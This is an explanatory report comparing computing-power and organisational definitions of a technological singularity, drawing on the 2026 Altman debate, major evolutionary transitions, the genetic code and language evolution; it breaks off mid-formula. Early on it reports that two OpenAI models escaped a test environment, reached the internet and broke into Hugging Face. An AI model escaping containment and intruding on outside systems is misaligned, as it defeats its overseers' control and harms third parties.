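# Can a technological singularity be defined by a change in language and institutions rather than in computing power?

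## What "singularity" has meant, and the two definitions in dispute

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point after which human affairs follow rules that nobody living before it could have foreseen. Most writers expect machines to bring it about, as computers outthink people, design better computers and leave humans unable to keep up. A second group of writers looks at how living things and societies store information, pass it on and organise themselves around it. They think changes of this size have happened before, including the origins of life and language, and that processing power explains little about any of them. The choice between the two accounts matters in practice because a forecaster who watches the wrong quantity may miss the event or announce it too early.

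### The dispute of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that, during an internal security test, two of its AI models had escaped their closed environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk made much the same claim about the singularity on X.

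Researchers disagreed within the week. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who direct an executive education programme in Sydney, wrote that a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. They found neither. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people start. Riemer and Peter also denied that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. Dengel, of the German AI research centre DFKI, wrote in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity* that people still build the better systems, which then help people build the next ones.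 In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge took the word to mean AI transforming civilisation in ways nobody can control or predict, most likely by designing its own successors. "We aren't there yet," he said, though he was happy with "foothills of the singularity", a phrase used by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

Altman meant something else. A year earlier, he had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the singularity happens bit by bit", as each new ability astonishes people, then becomes routine, then becomes the least they expect. The essay says that feedback loops had already begun, with scientists using AI to speed up AI research and the money AI earns paying for more computers to run it. Altman acknowledged that this differed from an AI rewriting its own code unaided, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

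The two sides were surprisingly close on the facts. Riemer and Peter also accept that models generate training data and write some of the software around them, within a process that people begin and direct. Altman uses "singularity" for a gradual advance that is already under way, while his critics reserve it for the point at which that advance no longer needs people. No finding about the Hugging Face break-in could have settled which usage is right.

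Other definitions were circulating that same month. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as technology that can improve itself, which is closer to the critics' meaning than to Altman's essay. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defined it as the point when AI produces better results than people do, and quoted an expert who thought Altman might be right in that looser sense. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term, considered several definitions and concluded that current AI met none of them. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that someone falling into a large black hole crosses the point of no return without noticing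 anything. If the singularity is like that, life still feeling normal is no evidence either way.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The remark from which all these usages descend is second-hand and one sentence long. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology "and changes in the mode of human life". Together, Ulam writes, they made it look as though "some essential singularity" lay ahead for humankind, and as though life in its familiar form would have to end there. The sentence contains no thinking machine. Von Neumann had worked on the theory of computing and had begun a theory of automata, and Ulam describes both elsewhere in the obituary, so the omission is at least suggestive. (It is also unclear whether the phrase was von Neumann's or Ulam's.)

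The phrase had a technical connotation for two mathematicians. A mathematical singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) puts it, because it has shot off toward infinity. Near an *essential* singularity, the function approaches no single value, not even infinity, and at points arbitrarily close to the singularity it takes values arbitrarily close to any given number. Nobody can now say whether the speaker meant this strictly, but the term suggests a failure of prediction, not a quantity growing very large.

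In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, joined this idea to the older word "singularity". The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is Vinge's 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine, in which he predicts "intelligences greater than our own" and compares the transition to the centre of a black hole. A decade later, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

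Vinge knew he was changing the meaning. He quotes Ulam's sentence and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he writes, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In other respects his definition is broader than the version Riemer and Peter took from it. Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one is a computer that wakes up; the others are a computer network together with its users, people joined closely to computers, and improved human biology. He counts the network route, which sounds like a change of organisation, only because the network as a whole might become superhumanly intelligent.

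Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to make the term popular, turned it into an extrapolation. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes the singularity as technological change so rapid that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The evidence is mostly about computers. Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, tells how he placed 49 famous computing devices on one graph and found exponential growth running through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how his 2005 book gets from such curves to a date:

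- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world by then spends at least $10¹² a year on computation, a billion times as much, so one year's purchases come to 10²⁶ computations per second (10²⁹ at the top of Kurzweil's range).
- All living human brains together also run at about 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. At that price a year's spending would buy a billion times the computation of the whole human race, and Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045.

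The arithmetic is easy to follow but leaves out what the machines would do with so much computation. AI Impacts notes that the date rests on hardware trends and a guess about how much computing it takes to disrupt a society. Asked in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* what had led him to his dates, Kurzweil again pointed to a graph of the price of computation from 1939 to 2023.

So a definition "in computing power" is a fair description of Kurzweil and a poor one of most of the others. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity in all careful accounts, but observes that the quantity supposed to accelerate differs: intelligence for Good, computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil, economic growth for the economist Robin Hanson. Good's argument turns on skill at designing machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer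 on the risks of AI, likewise puts the weight on minds that can make better minds. Even Vinge, who took his timing from the hardware trend, doubted that speed was the point, and asked whether a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Anyone who wants to replace the usual definition with an organisational one has to answer Good as well as Kurzweil, and Good is the harder opponent. (The argument that self-improvement would run away belongs with the intelligence explosion.)

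*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of the idea, cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. In this report, "singularity" means a change after which human affairs, or in earlier cases life, follow rules that could not have been foreseen. This is close to what Ulam reported, and it leaves open what causes the change. Biologists such as Christian de Duve use the same word for something that seems to have happened only once, which this report calls a "one-off event."

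### The organisational definition

The rival definition, in its strongest form, is that a singularity happens when information passes into a new carrier, meaning the medium that stores it and hands it on, such as DNA, speech or writing. The new carrier typically has its own code, a set of conventions that maps symbols to what they stand for or do. Those who use it can then coordinate in ways that the old carrier could not support. Old rules stop predicting events because the actors, and the instructions they act on, have changed in kind. This can happen without any single molecule, brain or chip computing more than before.

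No single author has put it in exactly these words, but several come close. In a discussion under his newsletter, the technology writer Kevin Kelly agreed with a reader that an "old fashioned singularity" was a phase transition, like water freezing, and that people had since conflated it with the intelligence explosion, which is only one way to reach such a transition. Kelly admitted that he had conflated them too, and thought that a phase transition might come long before any explosion.

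The most careful support comes from *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026), which examines which steps from chemistry to technological societies were truly hard. It identifies two, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language, and explains the difficulty of both in the same way. A code is useless without an interpreter that reads it and acts on it, but the code also helps to specify the interpreter. For example, the genes for a cell's protein-making machinery are written in the code that the machinery reads. Code, interpreter and the feedback that keeps them in step must therefore arise together. Once they do, evolution has possibilities that did not exist before. The biologist Carl Woese, quoted in the paper, called the result of the first of these transitions a "totally unique evolutionary phase space", where a phase space is the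 set of all states a system can reach. If this is right, it explains why nobody could have predicted the outcome from the old rules, without appealing to speed or intelligence.

The second support is the rise of human life on Earth, to which Vinge himself compared the coming change. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) report in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that scholars long attributed this rise to clever brains, but that two newer schools attribute it to society. One credits culture that accumulates over generations, and the other credits the human capacity to cooperate in large groups of strangers. If either school is right, the best precedent for a singularity was largely a change in organisation.

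The definition becomes weaker when its supporters apply it to the present. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) names three great transformations of information processing in Earth's history: life, human language and the current AI revolution. Its reason for including language is organisational, since language let ideas and institutions build up without waiting for biological inheritance. For AI, it stresses that the most complex information processing no longer happens only in the human brain, which is a claim about processors that Kurzweil could also have made.

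The organisational definition may also be too broad. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the singularity as the continuation of an acceleration as old as evolution. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose view Eden summarises, accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier ones. Supporters of the definition can accept the earlier cases, but they must still explain why these changes count as breaks in the curve when so many other novelties do not.

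### Major transitions in evolution

The biology behind this view is the theory of major transitions, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry developed in the 1990s. It starts from a puzzle. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, point out that theory gives no reason to expect living things to grow more complex with time, and that the evidence shows no general tendency of the kind. Yet animals and plants are plainly more complex than single-celled creatures, and cells with a nucleus more complex than bacteria. Their proposal is that complexity rose in a few large steps, each of which changed how organisms store and transmit information. The Information Philosopher's *The Major Transitions* reproduces the list of eight:

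| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in protocells |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA genes and protein enzymes |
| Bacterial cells | Cells with a nucleus and organelles |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproductive castes |
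| Primate societies | Human societies |

In much of the list, things that could once reproduce alone can afterwards do so only as parts of something larger. A liver cell has no descendants outside the body, and a worker ant depends on its queen. Biologists call this a transition in individuality, because natural selection now acts on a new unit. But Carmel and colleagues note that "major transition" also covers the appearance of a new system of inheritance, which often but not always accompanies a transition in individuality.

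The genetic code is on the list because it changed how inheritance works. Before it, on this theory, RNA molecules both stored information and did the chemical work. Afterwards DNA stored the information and proteins did most of the work, with the code translating between them, so the stored information could vary without also having to do chemical work. *The origins of life* (Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, 1999) places language last in the series, for a similar reason. Animal signals mostly concern the sender's present situation, whereas humans can use arbitrary symbols to refer to absent or imaginary things and combine those symbols by syntax, which lets them pass on knowledge to their children that isn't in their genes.

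The biologist Marcello Barbieri has catalogued a series of "codes of life", including codes for splicing genetic messages and for signals inside cells. Following the biologist Ádám Kun, Prokopenko and colleagues note that only two of these codes, the genetic code and human language, brought a major transition. Most major transitions brought no such code, so the organisational definition has only two solid precedents.

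The coordination half of the definition has weaker support in the human case. Several contributors to the journal issue that Carmel and colleagues introduce argue that human groups have become, or are becoming, a new kind of individual. In the closing article, Daniel McShea gives four reasons to think that no such transition has happened or is under way, and the editors call the field "still largely speculative". Courts and markets may well coordinate people in new ways without making a society into an organism, and the organisational definition requires only the new coordination.

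### Five questions for each case

Comparing things as different as molecules and parliaments requires asking the same questions about both. The questions below are original to this report. They apply to four past transitions (life and its code, language, writing and the early state, and industry) and to two accounts of the coming one, the intelligence explosion and a society of AI agents. AI agents are systems that pursue tasks over many steps and deal with people and with one another.

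1. *Was there a new carrier or code?* More or faster copies in an old medium do not count. Strictness matters here: Prokopenko and colleagues regard writing as an outgrowth of spoken language and give it no threshold of its own.
2. *Were there new institutions, or a new form of coordination?* An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that works whoever fills them, such as a court or a bureaucracy. Cells have none, so for the oldest case the question is about coordination in general.
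3. *Did the pace of change jump?* Eden's list of accelerating quantities is a warning, because a curve can bend sharply on one measure and hardly at all on another. Each answer has to name what it measures.
4. *Could anyone have foreseen the result?* Where there was nobody to do the foreseeing, the test is whether complete knowledge of the old rules would have been enough to work out the new ones.
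5. *Did the processing power of the single unit rise at the same time?* The unit may be a cell, a brain or a computer. A larger total, from more brains or more machines, is a separate matter.

The fifth question best separates the two definitions. A case favours the organisational view if the first four answers are yes and the fifth is no. It favours Kurzweil's if computing power rose but neither carrier nor coordination changed. If all five answers are yes, the case favours neither definition. This may be common, since bigger brains and better communication could easily have evolved together. Answering no to the fifth question does not refute Good's argument either, because a unit can become better at designing its successors without computing faster.

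## The origin of life and of the genetic code

The origin of life is the earliest event that anyone has put forward as a singularity, and its claim is easy to see. Before it, a molecule that happened to form on the young Earth left no descendants. Afterwards some things made copies of themselves, the copies varied, and natural selection had something to work on. No law of chemistry stopped holding, but chemistry alone was no longer enough to work out which molecules would become common. (Eliezer Yudkowsky also uses the first replicator as a precedent, in his case for an intelligence explosion.)

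The phrase "origin of life" covers at least two events. According to the RNA-world hypothesis, organisms relied on RNA before there was a genetic code. Copying a strand of RNA requires no convention, because each base pairs chemically with its partner, but translating RNA into protein does. Prokopenko and colleagues therefore describe life as having two origins, one of its hardware and one of its software. The organisational definition depends mainly on the origin of the software.

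In *New Biology for a New Century*, Carl Woese (2004) named that event the "coding threshold", the point at which organisms became able to represent a sequence of nucleic acid (RNA or DNA) symbolically, as a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Woese thought of it as a phase transition, in which the parts of a complex system become more connected until the system reaches a critical point and its whole character changes. He believed that language and multicellular life began in the same way. On this view, the new properties can be described in lower-level terms but are "neither predictable nor fully explainable therein", which is very close to the definition of a singularity as a break in predictability. But Woese took this idea from the general theory of complex systems and did not derive it for the genetic code, and he conceded that biologists can infer almost nothing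 about the primitive entities involved.

### How a code specifies its own interpreter

To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene from DNA into a strand of messenger RNA. A molecular machine called the ribosome moves along the strand and reads it three bases at a time. RNA has four kinds of base, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets, called codons. One end of a transfer RNA molecule pairs with a particular codon, and the other end carries a particular amino acid, which the ribosome adds to the growing protein.

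A codon and its amino acid do not need to touch. A family of enzymes attaches each amino acid to its transfer RNA, and if those enzymes made different pairings, the same gene would produce a different protein. *Base Pairing Promoted the Self-Organization of Genetic Coding, Catalysis, and Free-Energy Transduction* compares transfer RNAs to a programming language and messenger RNAs to blueprints written in it. It also contrasts the first genetic code, which had no earlier text to represent, with Morse code, whose inventors already had an alphabet to encode.

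The loading enzymes are themselves proteins, as are many parts of the ribosome, so a cell needs this machinery in order to make it. Woese put the number of components in the modern apparatus at around 100. Prokopenko and colleagues call such a situation an "algorithmic bottleneck" and require three things of it:

1. *Symbolic encoding.* A mapping links symbols to functions, so that the information is partly independent of the physical job it describes. In the cell, codons stand for amino acids.
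2. *Interpretive machinery.* Something carries out the mapping. In the cell, this is the work of the transfer RNAs, their loading enzymes and the ribosome.
3. *Recursive closure.* The encoded information helps to specify or maintain the interpreter. In the cell, the genome contains the genes for the translation apparatus.

A self-copying strand of RNA fails the first condition because it is a template and does not represent anything. A transition that fails any one of the three conditions may still have been hard, but it does not count as a bottleneck of this kind.

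The paper then puts the loop into mathematical form. Let *C* be the encoded descriptions and *I* the interpreter. A function *f* takes descriptions to the interpreter they specify, so *I* = *f*(*C*). A second function, *g*, takes an interpreter to the descriptions that exist after an organism equipped with it has lived and reproduced, so *C* = *g*(*I*). Substituting one into the other gives the condition for a working code:

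*C*\* = *g*(*f*(*C*\*))

A fixed point of a function is a value that the function returns unchanged, and *C*\* is a fixed point of the whole cycle. In a bacterium, *C* includes the genes for the ribosome and the loading enzymes. *f* builds that machinery from these genes, and *g* is everything the bacterium then does with it, including copying its DNA and dividing. If the daughter cell inherits the same genes, the cycle has closed. But if the loading enzymes often pick the wrong amino acid, the next batch of loading enzymes will contain those mistakes and make more of them, and the system will move away from the fixed point.

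The equation gives the conditions a working code has to satisfy, but not how likely it is that chemistry will produce one. To address that, Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to describe two linked games. In one, molecules that encode information and molecules that decode it do well when they use the same mapping, and the payoff is the amount of usable protein minus penalties for errors and delay. In the other, early cells share useful enzymes that leak into their surroundings, and free-riders can benefit without contributing. A better code helps cells keep their products and suppress free-riders, and clusters of cooperating cells favour whichever code their members share. If either game fails, it can cause the other to fail.

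The paper conjectures that such games have a saddle point, which is shaped like a mountain pass. A ball rolling down along the ridge approaches the pass, but a slight push to either side sends it down the slope. Early chemistry would likewise have been drawn toward a shared code and then, in most cases, thrown off by errors or cheats. This illustrates why the step might be hard, but the paper does not measure how hard it was. It estimates no payoffs for real molecules and describes its analysis as a diagnosis of structure, not a simulation of what happened.

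Two accounts of early translation also make the problem smaller. Woese suggested that early translation was so inaccurate that each gene produced a range of roughly similar proteins, which he called "statistical proteins", and that a gene was worth keeping if only one of them was useful. Wolf and Koonin's *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code* proposes that amino acids first helped RNA molecules to catalyse reactions, that RNA then joined a few amino acids together without a ribosome, and that full translation came last. On either account, a crude code could have been of some use well before it could specify a precise interpreter. Prokopenko and colleagues themselves allow for a long period of gradual preparation, but they say that the loop cannot close gradually. That claim is weaker than it sounds if an imprecise loop can become more precise over time.

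The genetic code may be only partly conventional. *Biophysical Interactions Underpin the Emergence of Information in the Genetic Code* points out that codons are not assigned to amino acids at random. The assignments loosely follow the amino acids' chemical precursors and how strongly they repel water, and less clearly their size. In 1969 Woese argued that many weak attractions between codons and amino acids could have fixed the assignments, whereas Francis Crick stressed that transfer RNA makes direct contact unnecessary. The more Woese was right, the more of the codon table someone with a complete knowledge of chemistry could have predicted. The table does not determine which proteins it is used to encode, and a chain of only 100 amino acids, drawn from the usual 20, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences.

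### Self-copying programs in a random soup

Researchers can watch copying emerge among random programs in a computer, though they cannot rerun the early Earth. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a "soup" that began with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in a modified version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest served only as data. In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair into a 128-byte string, ran it, split it in half and returned the halves to the soup. Programs and data shared the same string, so a running program could overwrite itself or its partner. The simulation had no set goal and no rewards.

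To detect a change in the soup as a whole, they devised a measure called high-order entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes minus the compressed size of the soup per byte. Shannon entropy is high when many byte values are about equally common. Random noise has high entropy but does not compress, so the two terms nearly cancel. A soup full of copies of one program compresses to almost nothing, so most of the entropy remains. As a check, the researchers also tagged every original byte and followed the tags as programs copied them. In an ordinary soup, the number of distinct tags fell slowly from about 8 million to 3 million. When a self-copying program took over, the number of tags collapsed at the same moment that high-order entropy jumped.

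Of 1,000 runs, 40% made this jump within 16,000 epochs. Only 3 in 1,000 did so within 128 epochs, so lucky starting material explains few of the cases. Switching off random mutation made little difference. When the pattern of pairings was also fixed, about half of the runs made the jump. Results varied widely between other languages. In a version of Forth where a single byte could copy itself, nearly every run made the jump within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no self-copier appeared, and the shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes.

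They concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs interacted and modified one another. Two of them have since revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs for self-copying, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover to know that a copier existed. They then compared the soup with blind search:

| How new programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
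|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Fresh random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Fresh random programs, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutating 1 byte in 100, all values equally likely | 440,000,000 |
| Mutating 1 byte in 100, instructions and the value 64 favoured | 990,000 |

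Random search does worse than the soup when untuned but better when tuned. The tuning builds in some knowledge of the language (64 is the distance from a program to its neighbour, which makes copying easier), and the authors compare it to starting with a soup already rich in life's precursors. The result fits older work by John Koza, who found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

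A program cannot spread if it never meets other programs, however well it copies itself. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from building long chains of copied pieces, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. There was already a hint of this in the original experiments, where a working self-copier planted in a fresh soup took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. So in these systems, the appearance of the first replicator and the break in the soup's behaviour are separate events. The break is a change in the population, which gives some support for looking at organisation as well as at the individual unit.

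*Computational Life* is evidence about how copying can start and suddenly spread, but it bears less on the genetic code than the word "life" in its title suggests. The experimenters wrote the interpreter, and no program in the soup can change what an instruction does. The experiment therefore does not meet the third condition of Prokopenko and colleagues, that the code should help to specify its own interpreter, and it has no counterpart to the coding threshold.

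### Happening once and being unforeseeable

Christian de Duve and the philosopher Colin McGinn call life a singularity in a different sense, meaning only that it happened once. All known organisms share a common ancestry and use nearly the same genetic code, so life and the code both qualify in this sense. In *Life and Language*, McGinn asks why life arose only once, given that conditions on Earth had evidently become suitable for it. He compares this to rain having fallen only once. He finds language equally puzzling and doubts that anyone has an answer to either question.

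A one-off event can still be predictable. *General Introduction*, which opens de Duve's book on singularities (2010), lists seven possible explanations for a one-off event in decreasing order of probability. The first is deterministic necessity, meaning that things could not have gone otherwise. Such an event would be unique, yet entirely predictable to someone who knew enough. The New York Academy of Sciences describes several of the other explanations in its account of the scheme. Selection may have left only one of many competing options, or rival lineages may have died out. A "frozen accident" is a choice among equally likely options that nothing could later reverse. A fantastic stroke of luck is near the bottom of the list.

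An event can also be repeatable and still end an earlier pattern. Self-copying programs took over hundreds of separate soups, and each takeover ended the statistical pattern that had held in that soup until then. After a few dozen runs, an observer could expect a takeover but could not predict when it would happen or which program would take over. Citing the uniqueness of life as proof that it broke the old rules therefore confuses two meanings of "singularity", a unique event and a break with an earlier pattern.

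### Was the step improbable?

Some people have instead taken uniqueness as evidence that the origin of life or of the code was extremely unlikely. The best-known version of this argument, made by the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983, rests on timing. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, and the Sun will last about 10 billion years in all. If evolution typically needed far less time than that to produce intelligent observers, humans should have appeared much earlier. If it typically needed about the same time, that would be an odd coincidence, since the life of a star has nothing to do with biology. Carter preferred a third possibility, that evolution typically needs far longer than the Sun will last. Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would tend to do so late.

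The delay could come from a handful of "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) defines these as steps that were unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. A planet that succeeds will on average do so *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through its habitable period, or halfway for one step and two-thirds for two. Carter first proposed one or two steps and named the genetic code as a candidate. Later models suggest that the Earth will become uninhabitable in one to two billion years, long before the Sun dies. If so, humans arrived around 70 to 80% of the way through the habitable period, which fits a larger number of steps.

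Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject the assumption that biology and its surroundings keep separate clocks. The atmosphere has held enough oxygen for people for only about the last 9% of Earth's history, and living things put that oxygen there. If each step had to wait for suitable conditions, a late arrival needs no improbable steps to explain it. This accounts only for timing, as the authors say. For the apparent uniqueness of events such as the origin of life they have other explanations:

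- *Lost evidence.* Life may have begun at least ten times, by one estimate, with a single line surviving. The authors give a later parallel. The ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting organelles from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated the event as unique. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something similar about 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, against more than 500,000 species of land plants, and could easily have vanished without trace.
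- *Incumbency.* The first successful organisms may have eaten or outcompeted any newcomers.
- *"Pulling up the ladder."* Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had first formed.

Competition and oxygen are both answers to McGinn's puzzle, since either could be the force that he says almost seems to have prevented a second origin of life. In discussing the Big Bang, he considers that an event might change the world so much that it could not recur. He says this would clearly not apply to life, but the evidence about oxygen suggests that it very well might.

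A similar explanation works for the genetic code. Woese believed that early cells exchanged genes on a huge scale, and that the code became nearly universal because it was "the lingua franca of genetic commerce". A cell with an unusual code could not use its neighbours' genes. *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells* tested this idea by simulating protocells that passed pieces of their codes to one another, and found that this exchange alone could produce a regular and nearly universal code. If that is how it happened, there is one code today for much the same reason that many industries have one dominant standard, and we can infer little from its uniqueness about how hard it was for a code to arise.

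The date of life's origin does not settle the dispute either. According to Mills and colleagues, life may have appeared within 200 to 800 million years after the Earth became habitable, which looks quick. Prokopenko and colleagues reply that a hard bottleneck need not take long to pass through. Chemistry might have to pass through it early or not at all, because systems that grew complex using RNA alone would lose the chance to develop a code. This is a fair point, but it leaves their conjecture compatible with almost any date. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they do propose a test. If the origin of life is hard, few Earth-like planets should have atmospheres altered by life. This would test the origin of life more directly than the origin of the code.

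The case for improbability is currently weak because it rests mainly on a uniqueness that has several other explanations. But the organisational definition does not require improbability, since an inevitable event could still have had consequences that nobody could have predicted.

### The five questions

1. *New carrier or code?* Yes, and the genetic code is the clearest example there is. If life began with self-copying RNA, it had a carrier before it had a code.
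2. *New coordination?* Probably. If Woese was right about gene exchange, a shared code allowed unrelated cells to use one another's discoveries. The evidence for this comes from the structure of present-day cells and from models.
3. *A jump in pace?* Unknown. The jump in *Computational Life* is in the compressibility of a soup of programs. Nobody has a measure of how fast chemistry was changing on Earth before and after the code.
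4. *Unforeseeable?* Probably, at least as regards what the code made possible. Knowledge of chemistry might have been enough to predict some of the codon table. That it could not have predicted the organisms built with it is a plausible claim which Woese and Prokopenko and colleagues argue for but do not prove.
5. *More processing power in the single unit?* Yes, in all likelihood, though cells have no agreed measure of it. Woese reasoned that cells with crude translation could make only short proteins, copied their genes inaccurately and so could keep only a few. Accurate translation removed those limits.

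The fifth answer makes the genetic code a less clear example for the organisational definition than its supporters would like. If Woese's picture of gradual improvement is right, better translation and better cells each helped produce the other, and there may never have been a time when only one of them was changing. That would weaken the supporters' argument that the cell became more capable because it had a code, and that greater capability did not produce the code in the first place.

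## The emergence of language

Language is the other case in which a new code brought a major transition. It appeared among creatures with minds, so it makes sense to ask what someone living before the change could have foreseen. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Brad Templeton (2004) used language as an example of what Vinge had in mind. Human ancestors without words could not have understood the beauty of poetry, however long anyone spent explaining it. Yet the path from them to us was continuous, and nobody can identify the second at which language fit for Shakespeare arose. Templeton thought "singularity" a poor word for such a change and suggested the image of a "blind corner", a sharp but not impossibly sharp turn that hides the road ahead until the traveller reaches it.

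Brian Atkins, a reader of the post, objected that Vinge had meant a particular event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He said historians might be able to date it to within a few days if machines improved themselves fast enough. Templeton, replying to another reader in 2006, wrote that there had already been a few singularities, and that people living after one may not be sure when it happened.

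The example of poetry shows why nobody could have predicted the results of language: people without language lacked the necessary concepts. But being unable to understand poetry would matter little if life had otherwise stayed the same, so the case for language as a singularity depends on what else it allowed speakers to do.

### The language threshold

Prokopenko and colleagues place a "language threshold" at the point where human groups began to combine symbolic reference with complex syntax. Reference to absent things matters most when one individual knows something that others need to act on. The paper takes an example from Szathmáry, in which early *Homo erectus* ran short of fruit in a landscape full of large dead animals. A cry at a carcass would have reached only those nearby, so whoever found one had to tell others who had not seen it what it was and how far away. The finder then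 had to recruit them and work closely with them to get the meat.

Conventional symbols let people refer to more things. A mimed lion is understood because it resembles a lion, whereas the word "lion" is understood only because other speakers use it the same way. This makes speakers depend on one another, but it also gives them words for things that no gesture resembles, such as a debt. Syntax then lets them combine a limited stock of words into new messages and put one phrase inside another, as in "the man who saw the lion ran".

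A honeybee that has found food performs a "waggle dance", from which its hive mates work out where to fly. The dance is minimally symbolic because it refers to something out of sight. But a bee cannot negate a dance, make it conditional or put one dance inside another, and no later bee can revise it. Prokopenko and colleagues conclude that bees did not cross the threshold.

These abilities also help knowledge build up. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet because each generation learns what the last one worked out, adds something and rarely slips back, so techniques come to exceed what any one person could invent. Prokopenko and colleagues note that even without writing, many societies kept a large body of law, history and cosmology alive through teaching, ritual and storytelling, though with more errors than a written record would have.

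Language is less clearly a code, in the strict sense, than the genetic code is. Words stand for things by convention, and listeners interpret them using shared rules of meaning and grammar. But a code should also help to specify its own interpreter, and language fits this condition less well. Genes build most of a listener's brain and speech only trains it, though without that training the listener would understand nothing. Prokopenko and colleagues acknowledge another difference. A codon means almost the same thing everywhere, while the meaning of a sentence depends heavily on its context.

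They again argue that the step was hard by linking two games. In one, speakers would save effort by using a single word for everything, while listeners would save effort if each thing had its own word. In some models of this conflict, the language flips abruptly from one extreme to the other as the relative weight of speakers' and listeners' effort shifts. In the other game, people who hunt large animals together do better than people who hunt alone, but only if each can trust the others to turn up. Shared words make plans easier to agree on, and successful hunts give people a reason to keep their words in common, so a failure of either trust or language can damage the other. As with the genetic code, the paper gives no estimates of real payoffs. It predicts that the gradual preparation ends in a sudden widening of what evolution could reach, which is close to Templeton's blind corner.

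### When words and grammar pay

Mathematical models give a more exact idea of where a threshold might lie. If every signal is a single sound, each new sound is closer to some existing one, so listeners confuse them more often. Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, show that this puts a fixed limit on the number of things people can successfully communicate, however many sounds they add. Combining a few distinct sounds into words removes the limit, for the same reason that longer codewords let engineers send messages reliably over a noisy line. Plotkin and Nowak describe this as a change from analogue to digital communication.

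Grammar can reduce the number of signals a community needs. *The evolution of syntactic communication* (Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen, 2000) examines when natural selection would favour it. If a community deals with 20 kinds of object and 20 kinds of action, there are 400 possible events, such as a lion running. Without syntax, people need a separate signal for each event, but with syntax they need only 40 words, 20 nouns and 20 verbs.

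It looks as though syntax should always win, but it doesn't. In the model, a word spreads rather like an infection and survives only if each person who knows it passes it on to more than one other. Let *b* be the number of occasions in a lifetime on which a person might learn a word, *q* the chance of remembering it after one such occasion, and *φ* the word's share of all the talk. The average number of people who pick up the word from one speaker is then

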